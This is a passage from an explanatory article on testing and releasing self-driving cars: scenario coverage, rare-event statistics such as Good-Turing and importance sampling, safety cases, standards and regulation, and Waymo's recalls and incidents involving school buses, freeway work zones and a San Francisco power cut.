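| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Cut-out at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |

In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals another one in front of it. The 0.3% amounts to about six simulated scenes, so a planner would have had almost no chance to fail at a cut-out during testing. Even in a common pattern, with one vehicle ahead of the tested car and another in the next lane, the simulated neighbour rarely drove at 12 to 15 m/s, although real ones often did. Maps can also cause gaps in coverage. Li and colleagues count only two roundabouts in CARLA's ten built-in maps, so a car on random routes will seldom reach one.

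This comparison is more useful than a single percentage because it shows which scenes to add. It can't show what the recordings lack. The 17,000 scenes last 11 seconds each, or 52 hours in total, and few rare events happen in that much driving. Mühlenstädt and Bause also report combinations missing from the simulation, such as following and overtaking in the same scene, but overtaking isn't one of their 18 patterns, so it is unclear what they counted.

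The 18 patterns covered 62% of the nodes in the two datasets. If that is the share of road users who belong to at least one pattern, the list doesn't describe what the other 38% were doing. To find such traffic without a list, Mühlenstädt and Bause trained a network to turn each graph into 192 numbers, so that similar scenes get similar numbers. A group of recorded scenes with no similar simulated scene would then be a gap in the simulations, even if no listed pattern described it. They checked this method only by looking at plots and pairs of similar scenes, so its error rate is unknown. The network also receives no information about weather, debris or what a pedestrian is carrying.

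### Situations that nobody has seen yet

A longer list of driving situations helps, but *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every conceivable one. Developers can still estimate how much the list is missing by tracking how often their test cars meet something new.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation, and each occurs on average once in 100 million miles. Together they occur about once every 100,000 miles, so in 10 million miles the test cars will encounter about 100 of them. About 905 of the 1,000 kinds will not have occurred at all.

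The developers don't know that there are 1,000 kinds, so they can't calculate the 905. They can, however, count how many kinds they have seen exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate uses that count:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / events seen

| Miles driven | Events seen | Kinds not yet seen | Kinds seen exactly once | Good-Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
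| 10 million | 100 | 905 | 90 | 90% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 368 | 368 | 37% |
| 300 million | 3,000 | 50 | 149 | 5% |
| 700 million | 7,000 | 1 | 6 | 0.1% |

The formula works because an event removed from the record would be new relative to the remaining events exactly when its kind was seen only once. If 100 events include 90 kinds seen once, 90% of the events would have been new. The formula doesn't require the kinds to be equally common. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the idea while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

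The estimate is rough when there are few events. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n for n events. That is a typical error of up to 8 percentage points for 100 events and 2.5 points for 1,000. With 100 events, an estimate of 90% is therefore clear evidence of a large gap, but an estimate of 2% is weak evidence of a small one. The formula also doesn't show which kinds of event are missing or how dangerous they are.

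One example of a kind isn't enough for testing either. After 300 million miles in the example, only 50 kinds are unseen, but about 815 have occurred fewer than five times. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) proposes measuring the total probability of all kinds with fewer than a chosen number of examples. With a threshold of five, it reports about 95% both for data from wearable motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions. This 95% covers only kinds with one to four examples, because the paper uses each kind's share of the data as its probability, which is zero for unseen kinds.

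All these figures depend on how finely developers divide the events. In one of Pal and colleagues' datasets, 1,533 recordings formed 14 categories when divided by activity alone and 78 when also divided by sensor tilt and intensity, and the share with too few examples rose. If developers put a dog, a mattress and a fallen cyclist into one category called "obstacle", they will soon stop seeing new kinds. Waymo's eleven types of rare scenario, for example, would give an estimate of zero as soon as each had two examples. But if developers describe every event in full detail, every event is new. They should therefore fix the categories before counting, and separate two events whenever the planner must handle them differently.

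The events also have to be a fair sample of future driving. Ten reports of flooding from one storm amount to one observation, and a record from Phoenix can't show how often something new will happen in Oslo. The formula leaves out any event that the car's software never logged.

### The mileage argument

Testing on ordinary roads has an important advantage over using a list, because unlisted situations occur there at their real frequency. A car's crash rate over enough random miles includes these situations even if nobody has identified them, but the number of miles needed is very large.

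Human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a self-driving car would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 14 years to cover that distance.

Kalra and Paddock made the classic version of this argument in 2016, in *Driving to Safety*. Li and colleagues put the distance needed to demonstrate a 20% improvement over human drivers at over 11 billion miles, with 95% significance and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement). The same fleet of 100 cars would need 500 years to drive that far. The distance is so large because crash counts vary by chance. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would have about 110 fatal crashes and a car that is 20% safer would have about 88. Chance alone typically changes such counts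 by about ten, so the difference is only just large enough to detect.

Less serious crashes are more frequent, so testers can measure their rate sooner. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) puts the rate for average American drivers at 1.9 crashes per million miles. About 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show a lower rate. But a car that has few minor crashes may still have too many fatal ones.

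### Making rare events common in simulation

In a simulator, testers can make dangerous behaviour more frequent and then correct for it in the calculation. This technique is called importance sampling. Each crash counts with the weight

weight = probability of the run in real traffic / probability of the run in the simulation

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one run out of 10,000 in normal traffic, and the planner crashes half the time when that happens. Its true crash rate is 1 in 20,000 runs. The testers change the simulation so that the other driver cuts in during half of the runs. In 1,000 runs they see about 250 crashes, and they give each one a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The weighted total is 0.05 crashes in 1,000 runs, or 1 in 20,000, which matches the true rate. Without the change, 1,000 runs would probably have produced no crashes.

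Other sampling methods can need far fewer runs than ordinary sampling. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that ordinary sampling needs 10 million runs to measure a probability of one in a thousand to within 1% of its value.

Importance sampling becomes unreliable when testers change many things at once, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all the altered decisions. If 20 decisions each become half as likely as in real traffic, the run's weight is over a million, and a crash in such a run can outweigh all the others. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to decide when one nearby vehicle should make a dangerous manoeuvre, and with what probability, while every other vehicle drove as in recorded traffic.

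In a related task, a network had to learn to cause crashes. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because danger is so rare in normal driving that the network had too little to learn from. Feng and colleagues solved this by removing the safe moments, 99.3% of the time steps, from the training data. They then compared the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Tests with normal traffic | Tests with the trained traffic | Reduction |
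|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the last two tests, a real car drove on an empty track while its software received simulated vehicles as if they were there. The tested car in the first row crashed in 0.32% of runs with the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often as with normal traffic. The number of tests fell by a factor of only 2,100 because the crashes had different weights, so each one gave less information. Unavoidable crashes weaken a pass-or-fail test, but they belong in this estimate because it measures how often the car crashes,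 regardless of fault.

After weighting, the simulated crash rates agreed with those from normal simulated traffic, overall and for each type of crash. This is strong evidence that the weighting works, but it doesn't show that the simulated drivers behave like real ones, because both simulations used the same model of normal driving.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, explain that the problem gets harder as cars improve, because a safer car has fewer dangerous moments to learn from. If only one moment in 10^r contains useful information, then under certain assumptions the random variation in the training signal is at least 10^r times greater than when training uses those moments alone. Liu and Feng also acknowledge that choosing the useful moments is difficult. In an earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), they warn against keeping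 only the crashes, because a model also needs near misses to learn what prevented a crash.

### Why unlisted events stay out of reach

The simulated vehicles in Feng and colleagues' experiments could change lanes to the left or right, or choose one of 31 accelerations, every tenth of a second. The method can find situations that nobody described in advance. In one crash from the related task, one vehicle cut in front of the tested car while two others closed in from behind and left it no room to escape. But the method cannot find situations that lane changes and accelerations can't produce, such as a mattress falling off a truck.

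The weights can't make up for this. If the model of normal traffic gives falling mattresses a probability of zero, their weight is also zero. Even if testers added a mattress by hand and the car hit it every time, the estimated crash rate wouldn't change. To include mattresses properly, testers have to think of them, build them into the simulator and find out how often they fall. If the true frequency is ten times the assumed one, the estimate counts only a tenth of the crashes mattresses cause.

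Feng and colleagues say that their study mainly covers road layout and moving objects, and that developers could add conditions such as weather by collecting large amounts of driving data. Collecting enough data is realistic for rain, but for an event that happens once in 100 million miles, developers would need to record about a billion miles to see ten cases. Even then, the estimated frequency could easily be wrong by a third.

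A simulator can measure how well a planner handles a known danger, such as a cut-in, in far fewer tests than road driving would need. Only new observations can show which dangers the simulator lacks, but a Good-Turing estimate from road data shows how often to expect them. In the example with 1,000 kinds, a perfect simulation of the 95 or so kinds seen in the first 10 million miles would still omit nine in ten future events.

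### Letting a language model decide what is rare

Developers could ask a language model to name the missing situations. It will probably suggest some they had overlooked, and each suggestion takes almost no effort to get. The danger is that developers will treat the model's estimates of how rare these situations are as measurements.

A language model learns from what people write and film, which isn't a fair sample of what happens on the road. A horse on a motorway makes the news, but a pale trailer against a bright sky looks unremarkable in a photograph, even though it may be much harder for a camera-based planner to detect. Rarity also depends on place, since a kangaroo on the road is a familiar hazard in parts of Australia but extraordinary in Norway.

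Good-Turing estimates can be misleading here too. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 scenarios, reviewers sort them into 50 kinds, and every kind appears at least twice. The estimated chance that the next proposal will be of a new kind is zero. But that estimate applies only to the model's proposals, and there may still be hundreds of other kinds on the road.

Guessed frequencies are worse than guessed scenarios because they are used directly in the weights, and nothing in the crash estimate reveals a mistake. Liu and Feng hope language models can help cars reason about events with little data, but they note that hallucinations (invented answers) still need investigation.

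A safer arrangement is to let the model propose kinds of situations and sort clips into them, while people check the rare labels and ordinary software counts them. Developers can then test the list of kinds on events that weren't used to write it. Suppose they collect 100 near misses after finishing the list, and reviewers can match 70 of them to a listed kind. The list then misses about 30% of near misses, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 21% to 40%.

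Sensors should pick out near misses, for example by detecting hard braking or a very small gap. If the language model picked them, any kind of event it fails to recognise could be missing from both the list and the check. People also have to watch a random sample of ordinary driving, because a car doesn't brake for a hazard it fails to detect.

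## Deciding on release, and what deployed vehicles then met

A reviewed envelope, a high pass rate and a coverage figure are not enough to decide whether to release a car. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and whether the evidence shows that the car's risk is below that level. Developers usually set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim.

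### From test results to a safety case

A robotaxi's safety case might begin with the claim that the car is acceptably safe in its ODD, then divide this into smaller claims about such things as pedestrians, following distances and school buses. American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers generally have to stop and wait.

| Part of the argument | Example |
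|---|---|
| Claim | The car stays stopped until the bus has turned off its lights and retracted its arm |
| Evidence | It did so in 300 randomly drawn test encounters |
| Assumption | The test encounters resemble real ones in traffic, light and weather |
| Residual risk | By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of encounters may still go wrong |

Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the cars meet school buses. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that its cars handle thousands of these encounters every week. At 2,000 a week, a 1% failure rate would mean 20 illegal passes a week. To show that the fleet makes no more than about one illegal pass a year, the developer would need about 300,000 test encounters without a failure.

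The full safety case adds up such estimates. For each kind of situation, the developers multiply encounters per mile by the chance of a failure and the chance that a failure hurts someone. They also need an allowance for situations nobody has listed, which is the hardest part of the total to defend.

### What the standards ask for

Several standards describe what this argument should contain.

| Document | What it asks of the developer |
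|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Find hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to pick out a pedestrian in glare, and reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level |
| ISO 34505:2025 | Derive test cases from scenarios in a systematic way and evaluate the results |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set safety requirements for the AI components of a vehicle and for their data, and argue that the components meet them |
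| UL 4600 | Write a safety case for the whole autonomous product, answer a long list of prompts about what it may have missed, and keep it up to date after release |
| AMLAS, from the University of York | Build the argument for a machine-learning component in six stages, from its safety requirements and data to its verification and deployment |

These five documents leave the acceptable level of risk to the developer or the regulator, so a developer can follow all of them and still set that level too high. UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, is mainly a check on whether the argument is complete.

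ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. An envelope contains only known scenarios, and road testing reveals unknown ones. But a software change can also make a harmless scenario hazardous, as Waymo's experience with school buses shows.

### What regulators require

In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. UN Regulation 157 sets the approval requirements for automated lane keeping. The UN forum responsible for such rules has also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which would require manufacturers to present a safety case, pass an audit of their safety management and report incidents after release. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the safety level at that of careful and competent human drivers, but testers still need a way to measure it.

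The United States has no such approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls. For driverless cars, a recall is usually a software update. States can add their own conditions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless testing and deployment. *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 let it restrict part of a company's operations instead of the whole permit. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported in July on proposed federal standards that would keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

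Regulators can also end a service. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that regulators revoked the permit of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Cruise eventually shut down. But American companies largely make the initial release decision themselves, and regulators learn much of what they know from what happens after release.

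### How practitioners decide that testing is enough

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop or test automated driving at nine companies in six countries. None used a single threshold. One compared the results with requirements fixed before the test campaign. Two used measures of performance and coverage to decide whether more testing was needed, and two relied partly on experience when the quantitative results were inconclusive. Two said that time and resources affected how much testing they did.

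Two practitioners described a release criterion based on saturation, in which the company keeps driving until it has enough data and the car's behaviour stays consistent with expectations over the accumulated miles. One of them released in phases, each with a mileage target. The other said it was hard to know how many miles are enough. This approach is reasonable for common situations, but a car can behave consistently for a long time because it hasn't yet met a rare one.

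Participants had many ways to add scenarios, such as road data and AI generation, but none reported an established method for judging whether coverage or realism was sufficient. One participant used a formal notation to lay out safety cases but still found no clear answer to what counts as "safe enough".

Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is. Even if the sample were random, up to about 28% of companies could have such a method, at 95% confidence. It wasn't random, since seven of the nine interviewees were people the researchers knew or contacts from earlier projects. None of the nine worked in the United States, where all the incidents described below took place. The interviews were open-ended, so someone may have had a method and not mentioned it. Still, the finding is more believable because published research has no agreed coverage score either.

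Song and colleagues combine the answers into a framework for deciding, from the evidence, between release, more testing, a redesign and release in a smaller operational design domain (ODD). They haven't tried it on a real project. Waymo has repeatedly moved to a smaller ODD after a failure, with mixed results.

### Stopped school buses

For each failure on the road, a developer can ask whether anyone had foreseen the situation, whether people knew the right output, whether the tests included the situation, and whether the fix held. Waymo's recall reports don't list the tests it ran before release, so readers can only infer whether those tests included the situation.

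NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, explains the school-bus fault. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Afterward, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

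Waymo had clearly foreseen the situation, because the cars usually slowed or stopped first, and the law defines the correct output. The error was in the priority between two rules. A rulebook that ranked waiting for a school bus above making way for it would have rejected the cars' next movement.

The tests may have included school buses and still missed the fault. The car would pass a test that ends once it has stopped, or one that judges only the next five seconds. To expose the fault, the simulation has to continue until the bus retracts its arm, and include enough other traffic to trigger the prediction software's error. Waymo may also have had a suitable test but not rerun it after a change that seemed unrelated to buses.

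Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It decided on a formal recall in December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The violations continued. A letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 incidents, and The Robot Report says five came after Waymo told the district about its updates. By late January the district had counted 23. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents came after the fix, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, when there are far fewer school buses to pass.

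At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board. One morning in January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

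A count of violations can show that the claim in the safety case was still false, because that claim covers both the car and the people who advise it, but it can't show whether the original fault came back. An envelope needs entries in which the remote worker's answer is wrong. If the cameras show flashing lights and an extended arm but the worker says otherwise, the accepted output could be to stay stopped and ask someone else.

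### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has made more rounds of repairs to address its vehicles' trouble with roadworks. The dates up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the later counts come from TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, which describes Waymo's November filings.

| Date in 2026 | Events | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix | Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how cars respond to closures |
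| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | Waymo limited freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles |
| June | None listed | Waymo updated the software and began to resume freeway driving on the 25th |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight in closed lanes | |
| 9 November | Three more | California banned Waymo from freeways on the 11th, and Waymo filed a new recall on the 19th |

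This is a listed situation, since construction zones are one of the eleven scenario types in Waymo's public dataset. The right output, staying out of a lane closed by cones, is also known. According to the recall report, the software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases the software put a sensible rule ahead of a more important one.

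Waymo probably tested construction zones, given its dataset, but tests that cover a category can still miss many situations within it. A test set with a thousand work zones on city streets may include very few where a car at freeway speed must choose between a hazard in its lane and a gap between cones.

The June remedy was meant to improve recognition, change the priorities and slow the car when it might be in a work zone, but it didn't prevent further incidents in November. The DMV noted that these happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In one, three cars entered an active closure near Burlingame. In another, a car tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo called the circumstances unusual and said there were no collisions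 or injuries. Outsiders can't tell whether the remedy lowered the failure rate without knowing how many work zones the cars passed through correctly. By 20 November, Waymo had stopped freeway driving nationwide and was still working on a new remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The incidents also came in groups, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a road closure that confuses one will probably confuse the next. Seven cars making the same mistake count as only one new situation for the envelope, but each one endangers the road workers, so the fleet needs a way to keep other cars out of the closure as soon as the first one goes wrong.

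Restricting the ODD is faster than repairing the software, but it works only if the restriction takes effect before the cars reach the hazard. In April 2026, a Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flooding, slowed down and still drove into it. Waymo tightened its weather limits the same day, while it worked on a full remedy. In May it had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. In November it reduced its San Francisco fleet ahead of a storm and then paused the service. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* nonetheless lists one car that blocked a flooded junction and another that the water disabled.

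### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo had prepared for a single car reaching a dark traffic light, which its software treats as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to the company's account, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They sent so many requests at once that the answers came late, and cars waited in the road.

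This can happen to a car that passes every test alone, because its requests share a queue with those from other cars. Suppose 20 workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 10 requests arrive each minute, nobody waits long. If 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to send a request will wait 15 minutes.

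Waymo's robotaxis caused serious delays during San Francisco's power outages. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes a text from the mayor telling Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of reporting by the magazine Fast Company, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more and says that people had to move about 60 cars by hand.

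A planner's envelope could include the dark traffic light as an input and allow "stop and ask for confirmation" as an output, yet still miss the problem, because whether that output is acceptable depends on how many other cars are asking at the same time. A commentary from Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis in the gridlock were blocking others, which is difficult to resolve if the software and the remote workers treat each car separately. Testers would need a scenario with the whole fleet, a realistic number of remote workers and a limit on how long a car may block a junction.

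Waymo said it would let cars cross junctions with unpowered traffic lights more decisively and improve its emergency procedures. Only another large power cut would show whether these changes work on the road. Crossing more decisively also creates a new risk, since a car that checks with workers less often will sometimes go when a worker would have told it to wait. Koopman argued that after the poor response to the blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

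### A child near a school

People may disagree about whether the next case was a failure. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl who ran into the road near her primary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead.

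A child appearing from behind a vehicle is a standard situation, and a planner's tests almost certainly include it. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl, and that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car reacted better than a good driver would have at the same speed.

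But 17 mph may have been too fast. Braking from 17 to 6 mph takes the same distance as braking from just under 16 mph to a standstill. So if the car had been going little more than 1 mph slower, with the same braking and the same distance, it would have stopped in time. NHTSA's investigation covers the car's intended behaviour around schools at drop-off time, including its speed. A test of that speed must begin before the girl appears, as in the earlier example of a child behind a parked van, and its writers would have to decide how slowly cars should pass a school at drop-off. The investigations were still open in November.

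### What crash rates leave out

BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 91% fewer with serious injuries. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, though its number of accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew.

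All of this is consistent with the incidents. Waymo reported no collisions in the recalls for school buses and closed freeway lanes, so those events don't raise its crash rate, and neither does a robotaxi that holds up a fire engine. A crash rate measures how often harm has occurred, and a car can pass many school buses illegally before a child steps out in front of it. For the same reason, the incidents don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. A release decision needs evidence from both crash rates and incidents.

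Mileage also becomes less informative when the software changes. According to NHTSA, Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. The release that introduced the school-bus fault came the next month, so no amount of earlier driving could have revealed it. That distance is also only a third of what is needed to judge the rate of fatal crashes.

### Turning an incident into new entries

After an incident, the developers first save everything that could have affected the output, including the software version, the planner's memory and any messages to remote workers. Memory mattered in another of Waymo's November recalls, in which a car had followed a police officer's directions at a junction, something then briefly hid the officer from view, and the car was involved in a collision. A test that starts from a single moment with the officer out of sight would give the planner no record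 of the instruction.

Once testers have traced the cause, people write the new pairs. For the school bus, the situation is a car that has stopped while the bus still has its arm out. Staying stopped is accepted and driving on is rejected. Some incidents change a verdict that seemed safe. Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, but the Cruise car tried to do so after its collision with the pedestrian still underneath. The envelope therefore needs a separate situation for a person who may be under the car, in which the only accepted output is to remain still.

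One pair isn't enough, because the developers could fix only that exact scene. They also need variants with other roads, distances and traffic. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the Austin district to review data collection on different light patterns and conditions, which is the kind of material these variants require. The developers should withhold some variants from the engineers who make the fix, then run both the faulty and the repaired software on all the variants. If the faulty version passes, the variants don't reproduce the fault, and a pass by the repaired version is little evidence that the fix works.

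Any change to a shared component requires retesting the whole envelope, not just the new entries. The school-bus fault, for example, came from a change to prediction, which affects almost everything a planner does. At two minutes each, 10,000 closed-loop scenarios take 333 hours on one computer, or a little over three hours on a hundred. Testers should use the version that will run in the car, since one of Song and colleagues' interviewees warned that models can behave differently after engineers convert them for the vehicle's smaller computer. Changes to remote workers' instructions or staffing also need testing.

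The developers must then check that the fix works on the road. Waymo's 12 citations fell within 51 days, or about one every four days. If failures had continued independently at that rate, the chance of two weeks without one would have been less than 4%. A developer could therefore require two school weeks without a violation before calling the fault fixed, and treat any new violation as a reason to reopen the safety case. Rarer situations, such as a citywide power cut, might not recur for years, so developers have to rely on simulation in the meantime.
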